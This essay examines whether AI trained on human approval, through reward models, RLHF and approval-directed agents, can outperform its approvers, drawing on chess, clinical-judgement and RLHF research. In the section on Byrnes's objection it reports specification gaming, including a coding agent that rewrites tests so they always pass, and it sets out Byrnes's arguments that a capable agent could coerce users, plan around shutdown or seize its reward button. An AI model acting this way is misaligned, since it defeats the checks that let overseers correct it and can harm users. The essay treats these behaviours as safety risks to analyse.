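# Can AI Trained on Human Approval Become More Competent Than the People Who Approve It?

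## What training on approval is, and what exceeding the approver means

Training on approval is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from judgements of its work. Someone picks the better of two answers, or gives an answer a mark, and training adjusts the system to produce more answers like those preferred or marked highly. The approver, also called the "overseer" in much of the literature, is the person or process that makes these judgements. It can be one person, a pool of contractors, or another AI model that applies written instructions.

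Developers train AI on human approval when nobody can write down a formula for success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to score the result from the robot's sensor data, but most people can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one. Whether a robot that learns only from human judgement can cook better than its judge depends partly on the training method and partly on what counts as better.

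### From imitation to reward models

Imitation learning, the simplest way to learn from people, doesn't use approval. Demonstrators perform a task, and the system learns to reproduce what they did. Developers can train a language model this way by showing it questions with example answers and training it to predict each answer piece by piece. This training doesn't score the quality of the answers, so a faithful copy of a poor answer counts as much as a faithful copy of a good one. The method also requires someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, which people find hard to control well enough to demonstrate a task.

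Judging is less demanding. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and had them choose the clip with the better behaviour. The contractors had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per pair on average. Even at that speed, people cannot judge everything, because a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and do the rest of the scoring. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

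A reward model attaches a number, r, to every output. Nobody supplies the right numbers. The model has to find numbers that fit the comparisons, under a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of these chances. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. After enough comparisons, the model can score outputs that no person has seen.

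Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. The standard recipe for language models goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first train the model to imitate written demonstrations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model. Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

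In the third step, the system learns from a prediction of approval rather than from approval itself, and approval is only a proxy for quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned score as a surrogate for the true reward. If training pushes this score too high, true quality can stay flat or fall, which is called overoptimisation.

RLHF is now one of several methods used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides their later training into imitation of good answers, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Such a program is an external check, meaning a test of success that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the output. A current chatbot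 that beats its trainers at mathematics has probably practised a great deal against external checks, so its skill is weak evidence about what approval alone can teach.

### The approval-directed agent

Three years before the experiments with video clips, Paul Christiano described a more abstract design in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An artificial agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions by the outcomes it expects from them. For example, a goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move it expects Hugh would rate highest after long thought.

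Arthur is often unsure how Hugh would rate an action, so he goes by the expected rating. How cautious he is therefore depends on how Hugh sets the scale, even when Hugh's knowledge is perfect. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, where Hugh would know for certain whether it is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0 to a crossing that ends in the river, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.995 to needless caution, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting has a slightly higher one, so Arthur waits.

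It matters more for the question of competence that Arthur predicts Hugh's considered judgement rather than a snap rating. In one version, Arthur asks what Hugh would answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, defines the target as how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection". Arthur only predicts the result of this reflection, so the hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh has time for. Christiano does not want the reflection to go on indefinitely, because very long reflection might change a person's priorities in strange ways. A few hours at a desk are closer to ordinary life and easier to predict.

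*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a training procedure. The system carries out most of its actions without review. Occasionally, at random, it submits a proposed action to a human operator, who scores it. Training teaches the system to choose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. The operator may consult AI assistants before giving a score, and the hope of raising the operator's competence depends on this help.

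Early RLHF and Christiano's approval-directed agent therefore have different aims. The contractors in 2017 spent a few seconds comparing each pair of clips, while Hugh, Christiano's imagined overseer, has hours to reach a judgement. A reward model fitted to quick choices predicts quick choices, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not convert them into considered ones. The model's scores may still be closer to the considered judgement than any single quick choice is, but that depends on the kinds of mistakes people make when they choose quickly.

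### What a rating contains

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = true quality + systematic error + random error

True quality is how well the work meets the standard set by the task, regardless of who judges it. For example, copying out a history essay in neater handwriting doesn't improve its argument.

Systematic error is the part of a mistake that recurs in the same direction. For example, teachers tend to give a neat copy of an essay a higher mark than a messy copy of the same essay. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled experiments in which markers scored more and less legible versions of the same composition, or of compositions matched for quality. Poor handwriting lowered the mark by 0.76 standard deviations on average, and by 1.03 for work by school pupils. Asking more teachers would not help much, because most of them err in the same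 direction. Training does not reliably remove this kind of error either. In the same review, markers scored typed essays about half a standard deviation lower than identical handwritten ones, and in nearly all of those studies the markers had been trained.

Random error differs from one judgement to the next, even when the same person judges the same thing twice. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year by hiding three samples from one bottle in a set of 30 wines. Only about one judge in ten scored all three samples within the same medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

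Averaging ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. If the systematic error is b and the random errors are independent with standard deviation s, the mean squared error of an average of n ratings is b² + s²/n. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, a single rating has a mean squared error of 1.25, an average of a hundred ratings has 0.26, and no number of further ratings brings it below 0.25. Which errors count as systematic depends on who is judging. A wine judge who overrates sweet wines makes the same mistake every time, but averaging across a large panel with varied tastes mostly cancels that mistake and leaves the error that the judges share.

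The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random error because it gives probabilities, so a reward model can fit a rater who sometimes picks the worse answer. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference between two clips is plain. The formula has no term for systematic error. If raters prefer longer answers regardless of content, the reward model gives longer answers a higher r, as if length were quality. Lambert lists several such biases in the data that developers collect: towards long answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong openings, and answers that agree with the rater's own opinions, which the field calls sycophancy.

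Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are high in noise and low in bias, while AI models' judgements are low in noise and high in bias. If that is right, a reward model can gain more from averaging over human approvers than over AI ones. However, the handwriting experiments show that human bias can be large on particular features.

The sum also assumes that true quality exists apart from what the approver thinks. That is plainly so for a proof or a medical diagnosis, but the right tone for a message to a friend who is panicking about a presentation may just be whatever the friend would prefer on reflection. Much of what RLHF teaches is of this second sort, since Lambert describes its main effect as a matter of style. Where the approver's considered judgement is the standard, a system can still do better than a hasty rating, but it is unclear what it would mean to do better than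 that judgement.

### Four senses of exceeding the approver

People who disagree about whether a system can surpass its approver often have different achievements in mind. There are at least four:

1. The system produces work that the approver could not produce.
2. The system is right more often than the approver's quick judgement.
3. The system is right more often than the approver's considered judgement.
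4. The system reaches a quality that the approver cannot recognise even when shown it.

Sense 1 is no longer in serious doubt. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. The people who gave the feedback only had to see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, and did not need to know how to move the robot's joints. The researchers designed the method for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

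Senses 2 and 3 both compare verdicts, but differ in how long the approver has to reach one. For example, an editor might accept or reject short stories after a glance at the first page, and be tired on some days and generous on others. A model trained on thousands of her decisions could average out the effect of her moods and pick better stories than she does at a glance, which would exceed her in sense 2. To exceed her in sense 3, it would have to pick better stories than she does after reading each one twice and sleeping on it. Her verdicts would then contain less random error, and perhaps less systematic error too, if a second reading corrects for a clumsy first page, so the same model could easily exceed her in sense 2 but not in sense 3.

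Sense 4 is a different kind of claim because it requires work that the approver would misjudge every time, even with the work in front of her. A system could beat her considered judgement on average, by avoiding her occasional lapses, without ever producing anything whose merit she would miss on a good day. Suppose that the best move in a chess position looks like a blunder to Hugh, even after several hours. His error is systematic, so averaging many such verdicts cannot remove it. An agent that always takes the action he would rate highest will not play the move, however well it predicts him. If a system does learn to play it, it must have learned to from something other than Hugh's verdict on that move.

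The four senses also require different evidence. For sense 1, it is enough to examine the work and judge whether the approver could have done it. Senses 2 and 3 require an independent record of the right answers, and sense 4 requires both that record and a trial in which the approver sees the work and fails to appreciate it. OpenAI's researchers reported that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The result shows how well approval can steer a model, but because the test measured the labellers' own preferences, it cannot show that a model has exceeded its approvers in senses 2, 3 or 4.

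The ambiguity can appear within a single essay. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano writes that the quality of approval-directed decisions is limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, and a few lines later that the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh. The two statements are compatible because the limit applies to a decision that Hugh rates as a whole, such as a chess move. The system can't exceed him in sense 4 on that decision. The second statement concerns a program in which Hugh's hypothetical ratings govern billions of small steps, such as which line of play to examine next. He could endorse each step after thinking about it, even if the final move is, in Christiano's words, "too subtle for Hugh to understand".

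## The view that human judgement is a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human approval will usually get stuck at a level its approvers set. Silver used to head reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton helped to pioneer the field.

Silver and Sutton criticize what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's proposal, or picks the best of several, before anyone has seen the results of carrying it out. The proposal might be health advice or a scientific experiment. They write that relying on these judgements usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

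Silver and Sutton illustrate the point with the history of physics. An agent trained on expert answers 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. They think an agent that doesn't test ideas against the world in this way becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

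Physicists brought up on Newton accepted Einstein's theory of gravity once measurements supported it, so they could recognise a better theory when they had the evidence. This is a reason to wait for results before judging, and a much weaker reason to doubt human judgement itself.

### Karpathy's Go example

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related argument in August 2024. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from winning and losing games and came to beat the best human players. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024), he imagines training it on human approval instead. Labellers would compare pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate these judgements, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check", and the program would learn to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

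Karpathy thinks this would fail, partly because people may like a position that is actually losing. He thinks a much worse problem is that the program would soon find strange positions, unlike any the labellers had compared, to which the reward model happens to give very high scores. Similarly, after too much RLHF, a language model may answer many prompts by repeating the word "the", because the reward model has wrongly learned to score that highly. Developers can add such answers to the training data with low marks, but the language model then finds others, so developers stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo could train for far longer because the rules of Go determine who has won.

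Karpathy still considers RLHF useful, partly because people can often pick a good answer more easily than they can write one. He also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly run reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model, in an open domain and at scale. That remark is now dated, since verifiable rewards have become a standard part of training. Karpathy thought it was hard to score a rewrite of Java code in Python, but a developer can run both versions and compare what they do. He also thought jokes were hard to score, and they still need people to judge them. He has since turned "bearish" on reinforcement learning for language models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

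### How high the ceiling is

Silver and Sutton's argument has four premises:

1. An action's score comes from a person's opinion of it, formed before anyone knows its consequences.
2. Training makes high-scoring actions more common and low-scoring actions rarer.
3. On some tasks, people underrate the best strategy available.
4. Nothing else in the training rewards that strategy.

It follows that the system will not learn the best strategy on tasks where people underrate it, however long it trains. The argument does not fully apply to current chatbots, because many are also trained against external checks. Where approval is the only signal, how much the argument matters depends on how often people underrate the best strategy, and it includes no estimate of that frequency.

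An invented example shows what the ceiling does and does not prevent. Suppose an approver would write answer A if she did the task herself, and the system can also produce B and C.

| Answer | True quality | Approver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A (her own) | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 4 |

Training on her approval steers the system to B, which is two points better than her own work and two points worse than the best the system could do. Because she rates C below even her own answer, training pushes the system away from C.

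So the ceiling is neither fixed nor set at the approver's own level. If a larger model could also write an answer of quality 8 that she rated 8, training would steer it there, and the work would improve although she had learned nothing. Only work whose merit she misses stays out of reach. Silver and Sutton claim no more than this in their remark about underappreciated strategies, but later in the essay they write that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That much stronger claim doesn't follow. If nobody could have written B before the system did, B already goes beyond what people knew, and the approver only had to recognise its merit.

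The argument therefore leaves sense 1 open: the system can produce work that the approver could not.

It also leaves sense 2 open, because a system can be right more often than her quick judgement. Suppose that when she rates at a glance, each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. She would then prefer A to B about 24% of the time, but the average of 100 such ratings for each answer would almost always put B ahead. For C, the best answer, averaging makes mistakes more likely. Single ratings would put C ahead of B about 14% of the time, so C would occasionally earn a reward. Averages of 100 ratings would almost never put C first, so a model that predicts her average rating would be wrong about C more often than she is.

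Whether the system can beat her considered judgement (sense 3) depends on why she gave C a 4. Perhaps she was skimming and would give it a 9 after an hour's thought. A system trained on her considered ratings would then choose C, but it would only match her considered judgement. To beat it, the system would have to average out whatever random error remains in those ratings.

If the approver would give C a 4 however long she thought about it, learning to produce C would be sense 4, which the ceiling rules out when she rates each answer as a whole. A reward model could still give C a high score by mistake, but bad answers vastly outnumber excellent ones, so such mistakes mostly favour bad answers. Suppose that answer D is one word repeated over and over. Its quality is 0 and the approver would rate it 0, but the reward model gives it 10. Training then steers the system towards D, which is far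 worse than the approver's own work. This is Karpathy's second problem, and a better approver would not solve it, because the current one would already rate D correctly.

### Rewarding consequences instead of proposals

Silver and Sutton propose replacing prejudgement with "grounded rewards", signals that come from the agent's environment. A health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor could earn it from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could earn it from measurements such as tensile strength in a simulator. For mathematics, they cite DeepMind's AlphaProof. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which accepts any valid proof, even one that looks odd to a mathematician.

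People can also supply grounded rewards. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who predicts from the recipe that a cake will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence. If answer C were a recipe with an unlikely combination of ingredients, the approver might give it a 4 after reading it and a 9 after tasting the dish. Both ratings are human approval, but a system trained on the second would learn to suggest the recipe.

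The remedy also leaves the choice of goal to people. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would then combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a single reward. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust how the network selects and weighs the measurements. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, in which the upper level optimises the user's feedback and the lower level optimises the measured signals. They hope a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of learning that needs no human rater.

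This would remove the ceiling wherever a measurement is a better guide to what people want than their opinion in advance. But a measurement can have its own systematic error. Suppose that drilling past papers brings a student's Spanish exam result to 9 and her fluency to 5, while conversation brings her exam result to 7 and her fluency to 9. A tutor trained on exam results will choose the past papers. It misses the better method for the same reason the system in the earlier example missed C, except that the error is now in the exam. The student's feedback can correct this only if she notices that she still can't hold a conversation.

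Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time. They count this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself. The delay also means that human approval will stay attractive to developers who need a score quickly.

Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

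### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents trained by reinforcement learning, agrees that learning from experience could produce superhuman abilities. He objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent's goals match people's.

Agents often find ways to score well that their programmers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent collected points by driving in circles while on fire instead of following the course. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes argues that if the fitness assistant's reward depends on the user's heart rate and step count, a sufficiently powerful version could do better by forcing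 the user to exercise under threat of death than by giving advice.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before an agent told to make paperclips had used up all the Earth's resources, though they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes replies that user feedback can only select among the rewards available to the system. If the system can weigh 100 measurements in any combination, and every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. He also expects correction to stop working once agents become capable enough. An agent that plans well will foresee that its programmers might switch it off and will plan around that, as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed. Until then the agents could be useful and profitable, so commercial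 success would not show that anyone had solved the problem.

Byrnes also points out that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, in their work on a safety method called MONA, treat effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger to avoid, while Silver and Sutton treat them as the goal. Byrnes thinks both are right. The ceiling therefore also offers protection. An approver who judges plans in advance will reject some excellent ones because they look bad to her, but she will also reject the plan to threaten the user, which training on heart monitor readings would reward.

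One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that people will have time to fix the problem by trial and error before AI can do irreversible harm. Byrnes answered that nobody can know the problem is solvable until someone solves it. He returned to the point in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), arguing that even if bad behaviour shows up early, the usual fixes work only because today's agents live in confined settings where they can do little damage. He mostly exempts current language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. His objection therefore applies much more to the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build than to a chatbot that gets some extra practice on checkable problems.

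Another commenter argued that specification gaming limits an agent's ability as well as its safety. An agent rewarded for papers that merely look good will not become a great scientist, so developers would have to solve much of the problem before they could build a very capable agent. Byrnes replied that developers could use a reward button instead. A person would tell the agent to earn a billion dollars and press the button only when the money was in the bank and an investigation had found nothing wrong. The person needn't understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from rare and delayed rewards, which Byrnes expects future systems to be able to do.

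A person presses the button to reward the agent after seeing the results. Byrnes thinks this would work until the agent could seize the button or coerce the person who presses it. Christiano's approval-directed agent has less reason to do this, because Hugh, on reflection, would rate coercion very low.

Byrnes does not think the button would work for research on AI alignment. The agent would learn to write whatever convinced him, and he takes the field's long-running disagreements as evidence that wrong arguments about alignment often convince people. A billion dollars in the bank is easy to confirm, but a flawed alignment proposal may look sound until someone relies on it. Waiting before pressing the button helps only if someone finds the mistake first.

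## The view that a model of a judge can beat the judge

Even if an approver consistently underrates some good work, as the ceiling argument supposes, a model that predicts her usual verdict can still avoid her random errors. Psychologists tested this idea on human experts decades before anyone trained a language model on approval. Their method, judgemental bootstrapping, is to record an expert's judgements, fit a formula that predicts them, and use the formula in place of the expert.

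### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each assessed the same 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists worked only from each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and placed each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

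For each psychologist, he used linear regression to find the 11 weights, one per score, that best reproduced that person's ratings. Like a reward model, the regression learned only from people's judgements, not from the diagnoses.

Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and compared person and model on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

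The psychologists had 861 profiles to judge, so they are unlikely to have spent long on each one. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can beat a quick judgement (sense 2), but weaker evidence that it would beat a psychologist who returned to each profile several times (sense 3).

### The lens model equation

To explain when a model will win, Goldberg used an equation from research on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model". This approach treats a person's judgement and the true outcome as two functions of the same cues, here the 11 questionnaire scores:

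r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The symbols are all correlations. The values below are Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists.

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the truth (0.28).
- R_e is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the cues (0.46). It depends on the task and not on the judge.
- R_s is how well a linear model of the judge predicts her judgements (0.77).
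- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas (0.68). It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained (0.08). It is above zero when the judge notices something true that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of two scores.

Replacing the judge with her linear model changes two things. The model follows its own weights perfectly, so R_s becomes 1, and the term containing C drops out. The accuracy of the model, r_m, is what remains:

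r_m = G·R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

Subtracting r_a from r_m gives the condition for the model to beat the judge:

G·R_e·(1−R_s) > C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from her own weights, and the right side is the accuracy she gains when those departures reflect real knowledge. For the typical psychologist, the left side is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 and the right side is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, so the model is more accurate by about 0.03.

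The linear model's success on this task was surprising because clinicians at the time believed that the pattern across the scores distinguished psychosis from neurosis, and that adding up single scores would be a poor substitute. The positive value of C suggests that clinicians did pick up a little from the patterns, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained this way.

### Averaging the judges instead

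Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, so modelling no longer helped.

The equation shows why. Averaging largely cancelled the random errors, which raised R_s from 0.77 to 0.89. C also rose, from 0.08 to 0.13. The left side of the condition was now 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 = 0.036, and the right side was 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.052. The right side was larger, which means that using the linear model removed more knowledge than error.

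Modelling and averaging therefore remove much the same error, so a developer who has done one gains little from the other. But a model takes much less work to use. Averaging 29 opinions on a new patient requires collecting all 29, whereas a model of the average requires only the patient's scores. A reward model saves developers work in the same way.

Neither method came close to 0.46, the accuracy of the best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses themselves. Since r_m = G·R_e, a linear model of a judge can reach that figure only if G is 1, which requires its predictions to correlate perfectly with those of the best formula. G was 0.72 even for the average of all 29 psychologists, so as a group they were weighting some scores wrongly, and adding more psychologists of the same kind would not have fixed this.

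One psychologist's model did reach 0.43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to tell which psychologist to model without knowing the diagnoses. Neither a psychologist's consistency nor their agreement with the group reliably identified the best one.

### How large the gain usually is

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks, including medical diagnosis, stock prices and students' grades. It included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which the judges received feedback. Replacing the judges with models of them raised the correlation with the truth by 0.07 on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks.

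The results varied widely, from models that did worse by 0.19 than students estimating people's IQs from inkblot tests to models that did better by 0.73 than students predicting scores on an attitude scale. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. This could be because experts are more consistent, though Kaufmann and Wittmann did not find clear evidence that expertise matters. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the estimated gain rose to 0.23, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

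*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found a similar result in a larger collection of 259 task settings, many of them in laboratories. Average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges.

In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the benefit of modelling people's guesses with the benefit of giving people an example to work from. In a preregistered experiment, they asked 1,440 people in the United States to guess the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. Some participants could first look at the temperature curve of a large American city of their choice, which cut the average error from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees Fahrenheit. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 guesses for a city and used the curve in place of the guesses. This cut the error by 0.63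 degrees for people who had this help and by 0.75 for those who didn't.

Smoothing the guesses with a curve helped most for cities in the southern hemisphere, where people made the largest errors, and had no clear effect for American cities. Averaging each guess with those for neighbouring months worked about as well. A curve can flatten an implausible jump between April and May, but it can't correct the belief that January is cold in Sydney. Real temperatures from another city, even an imperfect match, helped about five times as much as a model of the person's own guesses.

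### What the model takes from the judge

The model may beat the expert because it keeps the expert's skill and drops the lapses. Dawes (1979) tested that explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* by building formulas that ignored the experts' weights. Some used random weights, fixed only so that each cue counted in the right direction, and another gave every cue equal weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth in five studies.

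| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
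| Values of ellipses under a set formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in every row, but equal weights beat the models, so the judges' own weights added little or nothing. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters and whether it counts for or against an outcome, but bad at combining it.

In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Dawes reports that their ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, while a regression fitted to the survival times predicted survival from the features the doctors had recorded. A model of the doctors' ratings did no better than the ratings themselves, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list its gain as −0.01. The doctors had recorded features that mattered,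 but the survival data were needed to find out how to combine them.

These studies gave the formula a short list of numbers that people had already chosen as relevant. A short story can't be summed up in ten numbers, so a reward model has to learn from the ratings both which features matter and how much. It therefore learns what the approver notices as well as how heavily she weighs each feature.

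### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in neural networks that learned chess by imitation. They trained each model to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess, leaving out all games by players above a certain rating. They did not give the models the board position or the rules. They then measured each model's strength in games against the chess engine Stockfish.

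Models trained on the games of players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The researchers call this transcendence, meaning that a model scores higher than the best of the people who produced its data.

Perfect imitation could not have done this. If k players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator gives each move y in position x the average of the probabilities with which the players would choose it:

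f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

The imitator's expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one player does at least as well as the imitator. Zhang and colleagues prove this as their first proposition, and it holds however much data the model has.

The models improved because of how they chose moves from the probabilities they had learned. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players in which the most popular move wins, even with less than half the votes.

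Suppose that 40% of players would find the winning move in some position, and the other 60% would split evenly among six different blunders. A model that imitates the players perfectly plays the winning move 40% of the time. At low temperature it always plays the winning move, because only 10% of players would choose each blunder. But if 45% of players would make the same blunder and 40% would still find the winning move, the model at low temperature makes that blunder every time and does worse than the players.

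In the experiment, the models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. Its average chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions in which avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

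The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like an error-prone player rated 2000. As partial support, they show that moves in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players. But variety is only an indirect measure of random error, since players may agree on a move because it is the best one or because they share a misconception, and only a shared misconception limits the model.

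Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. The chess models won by playing popular moves more reliably than any one person in the data.

The same arithmetic applies to approval. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A about 0.4 points higher. Training that pushes hard towards the higher score favours A almost every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if the worse answer has a flaw that appeals to raters and lowers each one's chance of choosing correctly to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

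### Three ways to exceed a group

Voting is only one way a model can outdo the people in its data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and tested them using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Because the researchers had invented the facts, they knew what each expert believed and which beliefs were false.

Skill denoising is another form of majority vote. It requires that people make different mistakes about the same questions. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Only about a fifth of the experts knew the true answer to a given question, but it usually got the most votes because the false answers were so scattered.

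Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, but only if people write more often about what they know than about what they don't. A lawyer writes more about contracts than a chemist does, so a model trained on both will learn about contracts mostly from the lawyer. In the experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together teach a model nearly all of them, if there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects.

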